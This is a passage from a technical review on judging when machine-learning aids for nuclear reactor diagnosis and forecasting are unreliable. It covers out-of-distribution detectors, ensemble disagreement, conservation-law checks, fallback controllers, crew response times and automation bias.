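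Shorthill and colleagues point out that DARE is a poor fit for physics-informed networks, because such a network may work well beyond its training data, where DARE would still reject its predictions. They leave large numbers of inputs and other types of network to future work. In *DARE*, on Idaho's software page, Chen and Bao describe the program as an early (alpha) version. They have tested it only on feedforward networks, the simple kind in the EBR-II test, and on networks with a memory of earlier readings.

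The chosen length may be easier to defend in a more modest use, as a minimum standard for training data. Shorthill and colleagues suggest this use, which would require a developer to simulate cases closer together than that length. A reviewer could then see where the data are too thin before anyone installs the aid.

### Disagreement between networks

Another approach looks at the networks instead of the data. Wang and colleagues use it on models of the same reactor. In one version, called a deep ensemble, a developer trains M networks from different random starting points. The networks tend to agree where training data pin down the answer and to disagree elsewhere. If network m predicts μₘ and the average prediction is μ̄, the measure of disagreement is

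σ² = (1/M) Σ μₘ² − μ̄².

If five networks predict 638, 639, 640, 641 and 642 °C, their average is 640 °C and the standard deviation σ is 1.4 °C. If they predict 600, 620, 640, 660 and 680 °C, the average is still 640 °C but σ is 28 °C, and a filter based on σ can reject the prediction.

Wang and colleagues report that this kind of check can separate familiar from unseen data for both a simple network and one with memory, if the developer picks a suitable method and threshold. They also warn that the popular shortcut of switching off random parts of a single network, instead of training several, can badly underestimate the uncertainty.

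Distance from the training data and disagreement within an ensemble often rise together. *Physics Attention Transformer Surrogate for Rapid Vertical Instability Growth Rate Prediction* (2026) used an ensemble of five networks to predict how fast an instability grows in a fusion plasma. Disagreement among the networks rose with Mahalanobis distance, with a rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean that both measures put the cases in the same order. This correlation doesn't show that either measure catches errors. According to the paper, anyone deploying the method would need to measure how many dangerous cases it catches at a given rate of referral, and distance between inputs can miss some kinds of shift. The networks in an ensemble can also agree confidently on a wrong prediction, because they all learn from the same data.

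### Screening forecasts of a severe accident

Jeong and colleagues tested a distance check on a much longer forecast. Their network is a fast surrogate for the system code MAAP. It takes the first 2.25 hours of an accident from MAAP and forecasts the remaining 69.75 hours in 15-minute steps. Each forecast is fed back in as input for the next, so small errors can build up. The average error in the reference model grew about fiftyfold between the first step and the last.

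The main measure of accuracy was R², which compares the squared errors of the forecast ŷ with the variation of the true values y around their average ȳ:

R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)².

A perfect forecast scores 1. A forecast that scores below 0 is less accurate than a constant prediction of each variable's average, though calculating that average requires knowing the outcome. Jeong and colleagues counted any run that scored below 0 as a failure.

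Their screen calculates the Mahalanobis distance of each forecast state from the centre of the training data, then averages these distances over the forecast. It uses the ten continuous plant variables and leaves out the on/off signals for equipment and operator actions. The score requires no MAAP results beyond those the surrogate already uses, so it can serve as the test for whether to keep a forecast or send the scenario back to MAAP for a full simulation.

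Jeong and colleagues split their 1,100 held-back scenarios at random into two halves. They calculated scores for the first half, set the threshold so that 40% of those scores fell below it, and applied it to the other 550 scenarios. The screen accepted an average of 36.8% of these across four versions of the network, trained with different random seeds, and no accepted scenario had an R² below zero in any version.

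In the reference version, 18 of the 550 forecasts failed, and the screen sent all 18 to MAAP. Accepting the same number of forecasts at random would have had less than a one in 4,000 chance of avoiding every failure, so the distance helps predict large errors. However, 348 scenarios, or 63%, still needed a full MAAP run.

The screen did much worse on the highest temperature of the coolant leaving the core, the quantity that matters most in a severe accident. Jeong and colleagues counted a run as a violation if the forecast peak was wrong by more than 100 °C, if the forecast time of reaching 1,204 °C was off by more than an hour, or if only one of the forecast and MAAP reached that temperature. On average, 8.8% of accepted runs broke at least one of these criteria. In the reference version, 26 of 202 accepted runs (12.9%) did, compared with 21.3% of all 550 runs before screening. The distance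 ranked these violations only slightly better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.579.

One reason is probably that R² and the distance score both combine ten variables over almost three days, so a short error in the peak temperature contributes little to either. Conversely, the forecast with the worst R², −1.8, predicted the peak temperature to within 40 °C. No accepted forecast missed a rise to 1,204 °C that occurred in MAAP.

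Another weakness is that the check measures the distance of the forecast, not of the accident itself. If the network wrongly predicts that the core stays cool, its forecast may look ordinary. Jeong and colleagues illustrate this with a cruder check. They counted how often forecast values fell outside the range covering the middle 98% of the training data, and runs with more such values had slightly smaller errors.

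Jeong and colleagues chose the 40% threshold by comparing several thresholds on the same scenarios they used to test it, and kept the one that accepted no failures in any of the four versions. Looser thresholds based on the training distances accepted five to eight failures per version. The researchers say the whole procedure now needs to be frozen and tested on newly generated scenarios.

The surrogate's inputs also included information that an operator would not have: when equipment stopped or started and when operators acted in the MAAP run it was meant to reproduce. When the researchers froze these signals at their initial values in an earlier version of the network, the median R² fell to −4.68. They recommend the surrogate for screening accident scenarios offline, not for advising a crew in real time.

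### Why one accident family cannot test another

All 550 calibration scenarios and all 550 test scenarios began with a total loss of component cooling water at the same type of reactor and were simulated with the same code. Because they were split at random, the two sets should have nearly the same distribution of distances from the training data. The test therefore shows how the threshold performs on further scenarios from that family. With no failures in 202 accepted runs, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate among accepted runs is 1.47%, but that bound applies only to scenarios drawn in the same way.

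If the surrogate were given the first two hours of a steam generator tube rupture instead, its forecast might move far from the training data, and the screen would then reject it. But the network learned only how a loss of cooling water develops, so it might also move the forecast back towards states from that kind of accident. The distance would then be small, and the screen would accept a forecast of the wrong accident. Only tests on runs from other accident families, with the network and threshold left unchanged, would show which of these happens, so testing another 5,000 losses of cooling water would not settle the question.

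The EBR-II tests go a little further, because their harder sets lie partly outside the range of the training data. But they vary only the severity of one fault, the slowing of a pump, so they provide evidence about extrapolation to new severities of that fault and very little about other kinds of fault.

The table below gives the results for the harder EBR-II sets and the MAAP surrogate in the same terms. For the surrogate, the rates come from the reference version, and a "prediction" is a complete forecast.

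| Check and definition of "wrong" | Wrong predictions accepted | Right predictions rejected |
|---|---|---|
| LADDR, severe transients: error above 10 °C | 10% | 35.5% |
| DARE, hotter transients: error above 10 °C | 0% | about 60% |
| MAAP surrogate: R² below zero | 0% | 62% |
| MAAP surrogate: core-temperature criterion broken | about 22% | about 59% |

The last two rows describe the same forecasts and threshold. The share of errors that a distance check misses depends heavily on which errors count, so a developer needs to choose the safety-relevant quantity first and then evaluate the check on errors in that quantity.

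The scores also measure different things. LADDR and DARE check for similar cases among the stored examples, an ensemble measures disagreement between its networks, and the MAAP screen measures how far a forecast strays from the average training state. A good score on any of them is evidence that the prediction is right, because networks usually do well near their training data, but the prediction could still be wrong because the readings may leave out whatever has changed.

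For example, if debris blocked the flow through one fuel assembly in EBR-II, the fuel there could overheat while the total flow and the average temperature above the core hardly changed. Both inputs to the network would look normal, so the network would predict a normal fuel temperature. LADDR and DARE would find plenty of stored examples with the same inputs and the same answer, so they would give the prediction a high score and accept it.

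## Why the reliability of a detector is itself hard to establish

Developers can measure a detector's false rejections fairly well, because familiar transients are plentiful. Missed detections are harder to measure, because developers can only test the detector on accidents that somebody has imagined and a simulator can produce. For example, someone who thinks of a blocked fuel assembly can simulate one and see whether the detector catches it, but a risk analyst also needs to know how often the detector would miss accidents that nobody has thought of.

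The usual substitute is to withhold some accident families from training, as Aseeri did with SCOPE. This test is sensible but yields much less evidence than one might expect from the number of runs.

### Counting families instead of runs

A detector tends to catch most runs in a transient family or miss most of them. SCOPE, for example, caught nearly every run in four withheld families but only 8.8% of runs in the fifth, moderator dilution. Testing a hundred more dilution runs would make the 8.8% estimate more precise but would give almost no information about how well SCOPE would detect a sixth family.

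Let q be the share of unknown families that a detector would mostly miss. If a developer could draw n families at random from all the unknown ones, the chance of drawing none that the detector would mostly miss would be (1 − q)ⁿ. If none were drawn, the zero-failure formula used earlier for test runs would give a 95% upper bound on q of 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

| Families withheld, none missed | 95% upper bound on the share of unknown families missed |
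|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

SCOPE's five withheld families contain 482 runs. If it had detected every run, the upper bound on its miss rate would be 0.6% when counting runs and 45% when counting families. It missed most of the runs in one family, which raises the family-based bound to about 66%. The average detection rate across the five families is about 82%, with a standard error of 18 percentage points, and simulating more runs of the same families would hardly reduce that error.

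Even these bounds are optimistic, because nobody can sample at random from unknown accidents. The accidents that developers withhold from training to test a detector come from a simulator and are mostly single faults with a clear signature, whereas an unforeseen accident may well be slow or compound. The number of withheld accident families is also easy to inflate. Breaks in the hot leg and the cold leg could be counted as two families, although a detector that catches one will probably catch the other.

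Withheld families also stop providing a clean test once a developer has used them to choose a scoring rule or a threshold, as happened with both OpenMax and SCOPE. To avoid this, a separate organisation could keep some families secret until the detector is frozen.

### When detection can be learned

Theorists have asked whether any training procedure could guarantee good detection from familiar data alone. Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, set out the problem, and Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, extended the results. For a detector that only accepts or rejects, the overall error is

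R = (1 − α) R_in + α R_out,

where α is the share of inputs that are unfamiliar, R_in is the false rejection rate and R_out is the missed detection rate. Detection is learnable if some procedure, given enough familiar examples, gets as close as desired to the lowest achievable R. It has to do so for every pairing of familiar and unfamiliar data that the analyst considers possible, without seeing any unfamiliar data.

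Fang and colleagues prove that this is impossible if the analyst rules nothing out. The main obstacle is overlap, where the same reading can come from either a familiar or an unfamiliar event. A detector can bring R_in to zero by accepting every reading, or R_out to zero by rejecting every reading, but it cannot do both when there is overlap. The best compromise depends on α and on how the unfamiliar readings are distributed, neither of which can be learned from familiar data.

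A detector's reliability is hard to guarantee even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs don't overlap. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) shows that any finite set of familiar examples fits infinitely many arrangements of familiar and unfamiliar regions. A detector that guards against all of them has to reject nearly everything. The paper also proves that no procedure can guarantee an expected error below α(1 − α) in every such arrangement, where α is the share of inputs that are unfamiliar. If one input in 1,000 is unfamiliar, that limit is 0.000999. Accepting every input gives an error of 0.001, so the best possible guarantee is hardly better than having no detector.

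The positive results need stronger assumptions. Suppose that every unfamiliar input lies more than a known distance τ from every familiar one, and that the familiar inputs fit within a region of known size. The detector can then accept anything within τ of a training example and reject the rest. It never accepts an unfamiliar input, and its false rejections become rarer as training examples fill the region. Without the limit on the region's size, the method still works given enough examples, but no fixed number is enough for all cases. Garov and Chaudhuri obtain similar results without the minimum distance if the probability density of either the familiar or the unfamiliar data cannot change too abruptly.

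A reactor meets some of these conditions, since its pressures and temperatures are bounded and its instruments report a finite number of values. Fang and colleagues show that when familiar and unfamiliar inputs do not overlap, standard neural networks can learn detection only if the number of possible inputs is finite. A digital control system meets this requirement, but that helps very little in practice because ten instruments with 4,096 possible values each allow about 10³⁶ combinations.

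Assuming a known gap between familiar and unfamiliar readings is harder to justify. Most accidents begin from normal operation, and a small enough leak produces almost the same readings as no leak, so the gap can be close to zero. The smoothness condition doesn't follow from physics either, because it concerns how often each set of readings occurs, whereas the laws of heat and flow describe how readings change over time.

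These theorems cover the worst arrangement of data, which there is no reason to expect at a real plant, so they don't show that detectors will fail there. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors may succeed because real data and benchmarks are less adverse than the worst case. But any guarantee against missed detection has to rest on an assumption about the unknown accidents, and more data from familiar events cannot confirm that assumption. If two events produce the same readings, distinguishing them requires another instrument rather than more training runs.

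### Evidence from other fields

Researchers in robotics and self-driving cars have tested far more detectors than nuclear engineers have, and they report similar problems. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) review this work in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* and conclude that a detector's results depend heavily on which unfamiliar samples the testers choose. Detectors still do much worse on unfamiliar data that closely resemble familiar data. An event can also differ greatly in meaning from familiar events while its measurable features barely change, which fairly describes moderator dilution.

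*Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) reports that testers usually obtain "unknown" images by taking them from a second data set, withholding some classes from the first, or adding artificial corruption. In each case, somebody has selected the test conditions. The survey also questions whether unfamiliarity is the right thing to detect, since a model may handle some unfamiliar inputs correctly and get some familiar ones wrong. In earlier work by the same group, most out-of-distribution detectors produced many false alarms and misses when judged by whether the model had made an error. Hodge and colleagues likewise criticise studies that treat "unfamiliar" as if it meant "unsafe".

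The closest comparison to a plant comes from reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error to control something. Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, compared 15 detectors in six simulated tasks, including landing a spacecraft, walking and playing the video game Breakout. They trained the detectors only on fault-free runs, then introduced faults and measured AUROC, where 0.5 is chance.

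The main comparison covers four kinds of fault that could be graded in all six tasks: noisy sensors, missing readings, a sudden shift in all readings and a stuck actuator. Average scores ranged from 0.63 to 0.96, so most detectors did much better than chance. Some subtler faults, which could be tested in only some of the tasks, produced near-chance scores. The table compares two common detectors that examine one moment at a time with PEDM, which predicts the next state from the current state and the control action and measures the error.

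| Fault and task | Mahalanobis distance | Autoencoder | PEDM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over the four main faults, all tasks | 0.827 | 0.861 | 0.917 |
| Delayed readings, spacecraft | 0.504 | 0.507 | 0.733 |
| Gradual drift in the dynamics, swinging arm | 0.522 | 0.524 | 0.894 |
| Weaker response to some actions, swinging arm | 0.501 | 0.502 | 0.622 |
| Delayed readings, Breakout | 0.482 | 0.482 | 0.540 |

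A delayed reading is a genuine reading from a few moments earlier, so it looks normal on its own. Nuclear detectors that evaluate each moment separately, as DARE does, should also have trouble detecting it. A detector can therefore have a good average score on obvious faults and still miss almost all cases of a subtle one.

A detector's score can drift upwards during a run even when nothing is wrong, and a test that compares scores before and after a fault may count that drift as detection. When Mittag and colleagues labelled the later part of fault-free runs as faulty, 8 of the 15 detectors appeared to detect something. In *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), the team's earlier benchmark, one detector's AUROC fell from 0.90 to 0.54 when each score was compared with the score at the same moment in an otherwise identical run without the fault. Tests on nuclear plant transients could use the same control,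 since a simulator can repeat a run with and without the fault.

The scores themselves should not be applied to a reactor. The tasks were simulated, the faults started abruptly at a fixed time, and no test combined faults. The monitored software also chose its actions in a largely predictable way, unlike a crew in an unfamiliar accident. This predictability may explain why adding control actions to the inputs of the team's new detector raised its AUROC by only 0.01. The gain could be larger where actions are harder to predict.

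### How many rejections would be real

Suppose a plant has 1,000 familiar upsets for every novel one, and the detector falsely rejects 5% of the familiar ones and catches 90% of the novel ones. On average it will reject 50 familiar upsets and 0.9 novel ones, so the share of rejections that are real is

0.9 / (50 + 0.9) = 1.8%.

Catching every novel event would raise the share of rejections that are real to only 2.0%. For half of them to be real, the false rejection rate would have to fall to 0.09%. A conformal threshold that guaranteed this rate would need at least 1,111 calibration runs, and SCOPE had 142.

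The ratio of 1,000 to 1 is an illustration, but general transients at American plants are about 860 times as frequent as medium pipe breaks. A rejection is still informative, because it raises the chance that the event is novel from 0.1% to 1.8%. But crews who see 55 false rejections for each correct one may learn to disregard rejections.

How often the crew would see false rejections depends on when the detector runs. A reactor averages 0.43 general transients a year, so a detector that runs only after these transients and has a 5% false rejection rate would produce one false rejection in about 47 years. If it evaluated every five-minute stretch of normal operation with the same false rejection rate, it would produce more than 5,000 a year.

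Operating experience across many reactors could therefore check the false rejection rate within a few years, but not the missed detection rate. At one novel event per 1,000 general transients, a single reactor would have a novel event about once every 2,300 years.

### Checks that do not depend on training data

The best reply to all this is that engineers know a great deal about an accident before it happens. Water and energy are conserved in every accident, including those nobody has imagined. For the reactor's coolant,

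unexplained loss = F_in − F_out − dM/dt,

where F_in and F_out are the measured flows into and out of the circuit and M is the mass of coolant inside it. If 10 kilograms enter each second, 5 leave through known pipes and the mass inside stays constant, then 5 kilograms a second are leaving by some other route. Nobody needs an example of that leak to detect it.

An engineer can therefore argue that, if the instruments work, the check will catch every leak above a certain size, whatever its cause. That argument covers a whole class of accidents, so it does not depend on how many families a developer withheld. In effect, it supplies the known gap that Garov and Chaudhuri require, but only for accidents that upset the balance by more than the measurement error.

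The size of that error depends on where the engineer draws the boundary. Suppose 500 kilograms of water enter a steam generator each second and the same amount leaves as steam. If each meter has a standard error of 1%, the difference between the two flows has a standard error of about 7 kilograms a second. With an alarm limit at three standard errors, leaks below about 21 kilograms a second could go unnoticed. Far less water normally enters and leaves the reactor's coolant circuit, so a balance there is more sensitive. If the error in the estimated coolant mass is 200 kilograms, the water lost through a leak of 1 kilogram a second would exceed three times that error after ten minutes. Averaging over a longer period reduces random noise but not a constant bias in a meter.

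Coolant mass is hardest to estimate in the accidents that matter most. At Three Mile Island, steam had formed elsewhere in the circuit, so the indicated water level in the pressuriser, the tank that controls the circuit's pressure, was high while the reactor was losing coolant. A mass balance that relied on that level would have been badly wrong.

Familiar pipe breaks also cause an imbalance, so an imbalance alone doesn't show that an AI aid's diagnosis is wrong. It is more useful to check whether the diagnosis explains the imbalance. Suppose an aid labels a steam line break as a coolant pipe break, as the Korean classifier did. Both accidents can lower the water level in the pressuriser, the steam line break by cooling the coolant so that it shrinks. But after a correction for density, the balance would show no coolant missing, which contradicts the aid's diagnosis.

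Physical limits offer simpler checks. Water and steam in equilibrium have only one possible temperature at each pressure, and a heavy metal structure cannot cool by 100 °C in a second. Readings that break such rules usually indicate a faulty sensor or a wrong assumption about the plant's state. However, many serious accidents produce readings that break none of these rules.

Sensors the aid does not use can provide separate evidence. A radiation monitor on the steam line can support or contradict a diagnosis of tube rupture, provided the accident has not disabled both sets of instruments. This fits existing practice. Walker, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) note in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Technology for Predictive Maintenance* that nuclear plant staff do not rely on a single source of data to make a decision.

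Ferreira and colleagues also recommend adding plausibility checks to monitors that learn from data, though they regard combining several monitors as an open problem. One difficulty is that false alarms add up. Five independent checks that each falsely reject 1% of familiar events would together reject 4.9% of them, so again only a small share of rejections would be correct.

The larger difficulty is that physical checks and learned detectors may miss the same accidents. A moderator dilution can leave the mass balance perfect, and a blocked fuel assembly can leave the overall energy balance looking normal. Detecting the dilution takes a boron or reactivity balance, and detecting the blockage takes local temperature measurements. An engineer must have thought of the accident to know that such a check is needed.

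## What happens after the aid is judged unreliable

When a detector or a physical check rejects an aid's output, the crew must still manage the accident. Little research covers this stage. Ferreira and colleagues note that most studies of machine-learning monitors examine how to raise an alert but not what the system should do next. A rejection makes the plant safer only if whatever replaces the advice works and there is enough time left to use it.

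### The main fallbacks

The simplest fallback is to remove the advice from the screen and have the crew follow the plant's procedures. A rejection by the detector triggers this at once, but the crew may need minutes to find the right procedure. Cho and Lee point out that large pressurised water reactors have many complex procedures for abnormal events, which makes it hard to pick the correct one under time pressure. Crews can start emergency procedures without a full diagnosis because plants organise them partly around basic safety functions, such as cooling the core. Whether the advice can be restored depends on the detector. SCOPE never reverses a rejection, so the advice stays off. This fallback fails if the crew picks the wrong procedure or doesn't notice that the advice has gone.

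A plant could instead leave the advice on the screen with a warning, which makes most sense for a borderline score. Cho and Lee's display has much of what such a warning needs. It lists candidate diagnoses, compares the plant's readings with the entry conditions of the matching procedures, and indicates whether a faulty instrument may explain the symptoms. No handover is necessary, and the warning can clear when the score falls, but the crew may act on the bad advice anyway.

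Another option is to recalculate the forecast with a physics code, as Jeong and colleagues do when their screen sends a scenario back to MAAP. That works for an analyst at a desk, but codes such as RELAP are too slow to support operators in real time, according to *A Long-term Dependent and Trustworthy Approach to Reactor Accident Prognosis* (2022). Even the desktop simulator behind the public accident data set ran at roughly the speed of a real plant, so its forecast would arrive at about the same time as the events. The code also requires what has broken and how badly as input, and this is in doubt after a rejection. In an accident that lasts many hours, engineers may be able to work this out, and could go back to the aid if its forecast matched the code's.

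If the software controls equipment directly, a monitor can hand control to a simpler program that engineers have already proven. The monitor switches when the plant gets close to the limit of what the simpler program can handle. The handover can take less than a second, and control can return to the original software once the plant is well within that limit. This arrangement fails if engineers set the limit in the wrong place or the monitor switches too late.

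If the plant is not behaving as the aid predicted, or no available action looks safe, the crew's last resort is to shut the reactor down. Control rods go in within seconds, but staff must understand what went wrong before restarting the reactor. *An Application of ASP in Nuclear Engineering* (2020) notes that when operators act too late, readings reach the automatic trip points and a shutdown becomes unavoidable. A shutdown stops the chain reaction, but radioactive decay keeps producing heat, and the fuel at Fukushima melted after the reactors had shut down. Crews also often cannot use shutdown as a fallback for a diagnosis aid, because a system like SCOPE may only start work after the reactor has tripped.

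For some rejected outputs, fixing the problem is better than using a fallback. Ferreira and colleagues suggest that if a single sensor has failed, the system can switch to a backup sensor and recalculate the output.

### Switching to a proven controller

Control engineers call the combination of a complex controller, a monitor and a simple backup the Simplex architecture. Ferreira and colleagues cite a version by Phan and colleagues in which the complex controller is a neural network that normally runs the system. The monitor has to switch control to the backup before the system reaches a state from which the backup can't recover.

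Let R be the recoverable region, meaning all the states from which the backup will always keep the plant within its safety limits. Suppose the monitor checks the state x every Δ seconds and a handover takes δ seconds. The network may stay in control until the next check only if

Reach(x, Δ + δ) ⊆ R,

where the left side stands for every state the plant could reach in that time, whatever the network does. If the next check fails, the plant will still be inside R when the backup takes over. Repeating the argument at every check gives a guarantee that holds however bad the network is. The monitor does not even have to recognise unfamiliar readings, which is a large advantage over an out-of-distribution detector.

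The sodium-cooled EBR-II reactor can serve as an example. In the studies described below, its peak fuel temperature is normally about 600 °C and the limit is 685 °C. Suppose, with invented figures, that the fuel heats up by at most 2 °C a second and rises a further 15 °C after the backup takes over. R then consists of temperatures up to 670 °C. With a check every 5 seconds and a 2-second handover, the monitor has to switch at

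670 − 2 × (5 + 2) = 656 °C.

With a check every 100 seconds, it would have to switch at 670 − 2 × 102 = 466 °C. That is far below the normal temperature, so the network could never run the reactor.

The guarantee also depends on R being correct. Engineers can calculate R for a fully working plant, but an accident can change the plant. If the backup relies on a pump that has failed, the true region is smaller than the one in the monitor's software, and the handover comes too late. The monitor also needs the plant's current state as an input. EBR-II's operators can't observe its peak fuel temperature, so the monitor would need an estimate. If a neural network produced that estimate, the monitor would have the same reliability problem as the aid.

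Ferreira and colleagues describe a similar problem with self-driving cars: it is hard to build a simple controller that doesn't need machine learning to interpret the road. Designers usually fall back on the human driver or on emergency braking. Handing over to a driver is hazardous when there is little time to react, and sudden braking can be dangerous on a motorway. Reactors are easier in one respect, because instruments measure many of the important pressures, flows and temperatures directly. But most nuclear aids only advise, so the crew is the backup controller, and δ may be several minutes.

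### How NAMAC chooses and checks an action

The demonstration system for EBR-II, called NAMAC for short, shows how a nuclear aid might include a fallback. Its two networks, one for diagnosis and one for prediction, estimate the fuel's peak temperature and forecast how speeding up the healthy pump would change it. *Development and Assessment of a Nearly Autonomous Management and Control System* describes how the system uses them to choose and check an action:

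1. A strategy inventory lists the available actions, which combine a final speed for the healthy pump with a fuel temperature at which to start speeding it up.
2. A ranking step picks the action with the largest safety margin, which is 685 °C minus the highest temperature that the prediction network forecasts over about 200 seconds. If no action meets the safety limit, the system calls for a shutdown.
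3. Once the operator has acted, a discrepancy check compares the forecast temperature with the diagnosis network's current estimate, and calls for a shutdown if the gap is too large.

Ten seconds after the fault in the pump slowdown it was trained on, NAMAC recommended immediately raising the other pump to 150% speed. It forecast a peak fuel temperature of 664.1 °C, and the simulated fuel peaked at 655.5 °C. With no action, the fuel passed the limit and reached 698.8 °C at 53.5 seconds after the fault.

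The developers switched off the discrepancy check for the tests outside the training range. In those tests, NAMAC often forecast a safe outcome for severe transients that turned out unsafe. They write that the check would detect such cases and recommend an immediate shutdown, but because the check was off, the tests do not show how many it would catch or how quickly.

Lin, Athe and colleagues (2021), in *Digital-Twin-Based Improvements to Diagnosis, Prognosis, Strategy Assessment, and Discrepancy Checking*, tested an improved version with the check switched on. It uses networks with a memory of earlier readings and ranks actions by their effects on fuel temperature, reactor power and the load on the pump. For both fuel temperature and power, the check calculates

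ζ = (root-mean-square gap between forecast and current values) / (initial value),

and calls for a shutdown if either result exceeds 10%. It runs 100 and 200 seconds into the simulation. In an example within the training range, every value of ζ was below 1%.

Lin and colleagues then simulated 46 pump failures of different speeds and sizes. Forecast errors grew sharply when the pump lost all its torque, or lost torque faster than 5% a second. Three cases exceeded the 10% limit for fuel temperature. In all three, the pump lost all its torque at 10% a second, so the check did respond to the most extreme failures.

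The 10% limit is very loose, though, and Lin and colleagues say they chose it only for demonstration. Ten percent of 600 °C is 60 °C, and the fuel normally runs only 85 °C below its limit. If NAMAC forecast a steady 640 °C and the fuel was at 699 °C, ζ would be 9.8% and the reactor would keep running.

The timing is also a problem. The first check comes 80 seconds after the recommendation, and in the original study's pump slowdown, the fuel would have exceeded its limit by then if nobody had acted. A continuous check would be better, but it still couldn't detect an error until the plant departed from the forecast. LADDR, or the ensemble check that Wang and colleagues tried on NAMAC's diagnosis networks, can reject an output before anyone acts on it. The discrepancy check may catch an error that started from familiar-looking readings, so there is a reasonable case for using both kinds of check.

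The fuel-temperature comparison has a more basic weakness. It compares two neural networks that learned from the same simulator, so both could be wrong together. Lee, in *Development of the Machine Learning-based Safety Significant Factor Inference Model*, found that a diagnosis network developed for NAMAC gave good estimates when pump conditions were up to 20% outside the training range, but poor ones further out. Comparing power is sounder because it uses sensor readings, but the power discrepancy stayed below 10% in all 46 tests, including the three extreme failures.

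If the aid is put back into use after a rejection, its prediction network needs some recent history. In the improved version, the root-mean-square error was about 47 °C with no history and about 3 °C with five seconds of readings, so restarting the software would not take long. The crew would probably take much longer to decide whether to trust the aid again.

All these results come from the same simulator that generated the training data, which the developers paused while NAMAC worked out its advice.

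### Whether there is enough time

A real reactor doesn't pause. For a rejection to help the crew,

t_detect + t_notice + t_reorient + t_act ≤ t_available.

The crew has to notice the rejection, work out what is happening without the aid, and then carry out the right actions. In the tests that *Safety-Calibrated Out-of-Distribution Prediction via Contrastive Embeddings for Safety-Critical Systems* describes, SCOPE's median time to rejection is about 290 seconds, which is how long its first window of readings takes to fill.

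The pump slowdown at EBR-II can represent a fast accident, and a boron dilution at a pressurised water reactor running at power can represent a slow one. The NRC's Standard Review Plan, which its staff use to assess licence applications, calls for at least 15 minutes between the alarm and the loss of shutdown margin if the crew has to stop the dilution. Shutdown margin is the reserve that ensures the control rods can stop the chain reaction and keep it stopped. The crew times in the table are assumptions.

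| | Pump slowdown | Boron dilution |
|---|---|---|
| Time available | less than 53.5 s after the fault | 900 s after the alarm |
| Detection (SCOPE's median) | 290 s | 290 s |
| Crew notices the rejection | 30 s | 30 s |
| Crew reorients itself | 300 s | 300 s |
| Crew acts | 120 s | 120 s |
| Total | 740 s | 740 s |
| Result | over 11 minutes too late | 160 s to spare |

Aseeri designed SCOPE for a different type of reactor from EBR-II, so the pump column only indicates scale. Still, the crew could not plausibly act in time, because the limit comes almost four minutes before the detector can respond. Even NAMAC's 10-second diagnosis would leave only about 43 seconds for everything else, so an accident this fast needs an automatic response.

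The crew would have enough time to respond to the dilution if SCOPE issued a rejection early, but SCOPE missed most dilutions in its tests, so it would usually not issue one at all. A rejection can also come late, since SCOPE may accept the early windows of a run and reject a later one. The crew needs 450 of the 900 seconds available, so a rejection is useful only within the first 450 seconds. A rejection at 600 seconds would leave the crew 150 seconds short.

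Keeping the window running during normal operation would save time, because it would already be full when the alarm sounds. But the first windows after the alarm would then hold mostly steady readings, which SCOPE has not learned to accept, so it might reject even familiar accidents.

### Why a late withdrawal can leave the crew worse off

The 300 seconds for reorientation is the least certain figure in the table, and reorientation may take longer for a crew that has just lost an aid than for one that never had it. An unaided crew starts its own diagnosis at the first alarm. A crew with an aid may spend the first few minutes confirming the aid's diagnosis, and may have stopped looking for other explanations by the time the software withdraws it. The crew may also have taken actions that were wrong for the real accident, which it then has to find and reverse while alarms keep arriving, in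 addition to making a new diagnosis. If it normally relies on the aid, it will also be out of practice at diagnosing accidents alone.

Stein (2026), in *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment*, reviews evidence on automation bias, the tendency to rely on automated output instead of looking for independent information. Stein focuses on engineers and regulators who review safety documents over months, not on control-room crews. But the experiments come mainly from medicine and aviation, where people often have to decide quickly.

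In a randomised study across 13 US states, accurate AI advice raised clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by 2.9 to 4.4 percentage points, while systematically biased advice lowered it by 11.3 points. When explanations accompanied the biased advice, accuracy was still 9.1 points below the baseline, which was not a statistically significant improvement over biased advice alone. This counts against the fallback of leaving doubtful advice on the screen with supporting evidence, although an explanation is not the same as an explicit warning.

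If those effects simply average out, this kind of advice does more harm than good once the biased version handles more than about 20% to 28% of cases. A good nuclear aid should stay well below that share over all transients, but it may go far above it in an accident missing from its training data, as the Korean experiment with steam line breaks showed.

Stein cites other studies with similar results. When trainee doctors read heart traces with help from a deliberately inaccurate system, their accuracy fell from 57% to 48%. Across several studies, clinicians changed a correct answer to a wrong one after automated advice in 6% to 11% of cases. Pilots in a simulator shut down an engine in response to a false automated alert, although they had said beforehand that they would not. Experts are less prone to these errors than novices but still make them. Teams did no better than individuals at responding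 to problems that the automation had failed to flag, so a second operator is not necessarily a safeguard.

These experiments measure the effect of wrong advice, not of advice that disappears halfway through a task. A crew that sees a clear rejection knows there is a problem, whereas the clinicians did not. The closest case in Stein's paper is the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors, the autopilot disengaged, and the crew did not perform the manual recovery the situation required. Stein warns against attributing the accident to automation bias alone, and a single accident can't show how often withdrawing an aid late does harm. It is therefore plausible, but unmeasured, that crews who lose an aid partway through a task could do worse than crews who never had one. An aid could also help before it drops out, for instance by drawing attention early to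 the right part of the plant.

Training can reduce the problem. Aviation studies found that exposing people to deliberate automation failures worked better than only warning them that failures are possible, though some bias remained. For safety reviews, Stein recommends regular practice without AI and having a qualified reviewer form a view on safety-significant questions before seeing the AI's output. Simulator training could include the same practice. Asking a crew to make its own diagnosis first would take time, which might be acceptable in a dilution but not in a pump failure that overheats the fuel within a minute.

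### Keeping the protection system separate

Since every fallback can fail, there is a strong case for keeping the automatic protection system independent of the aid. That system can shut down the reactor or start emergency cooling without a diagnosis or a crew decision, even in an accident that nobody foresaw, but only if a measurement passes a fixed limit.

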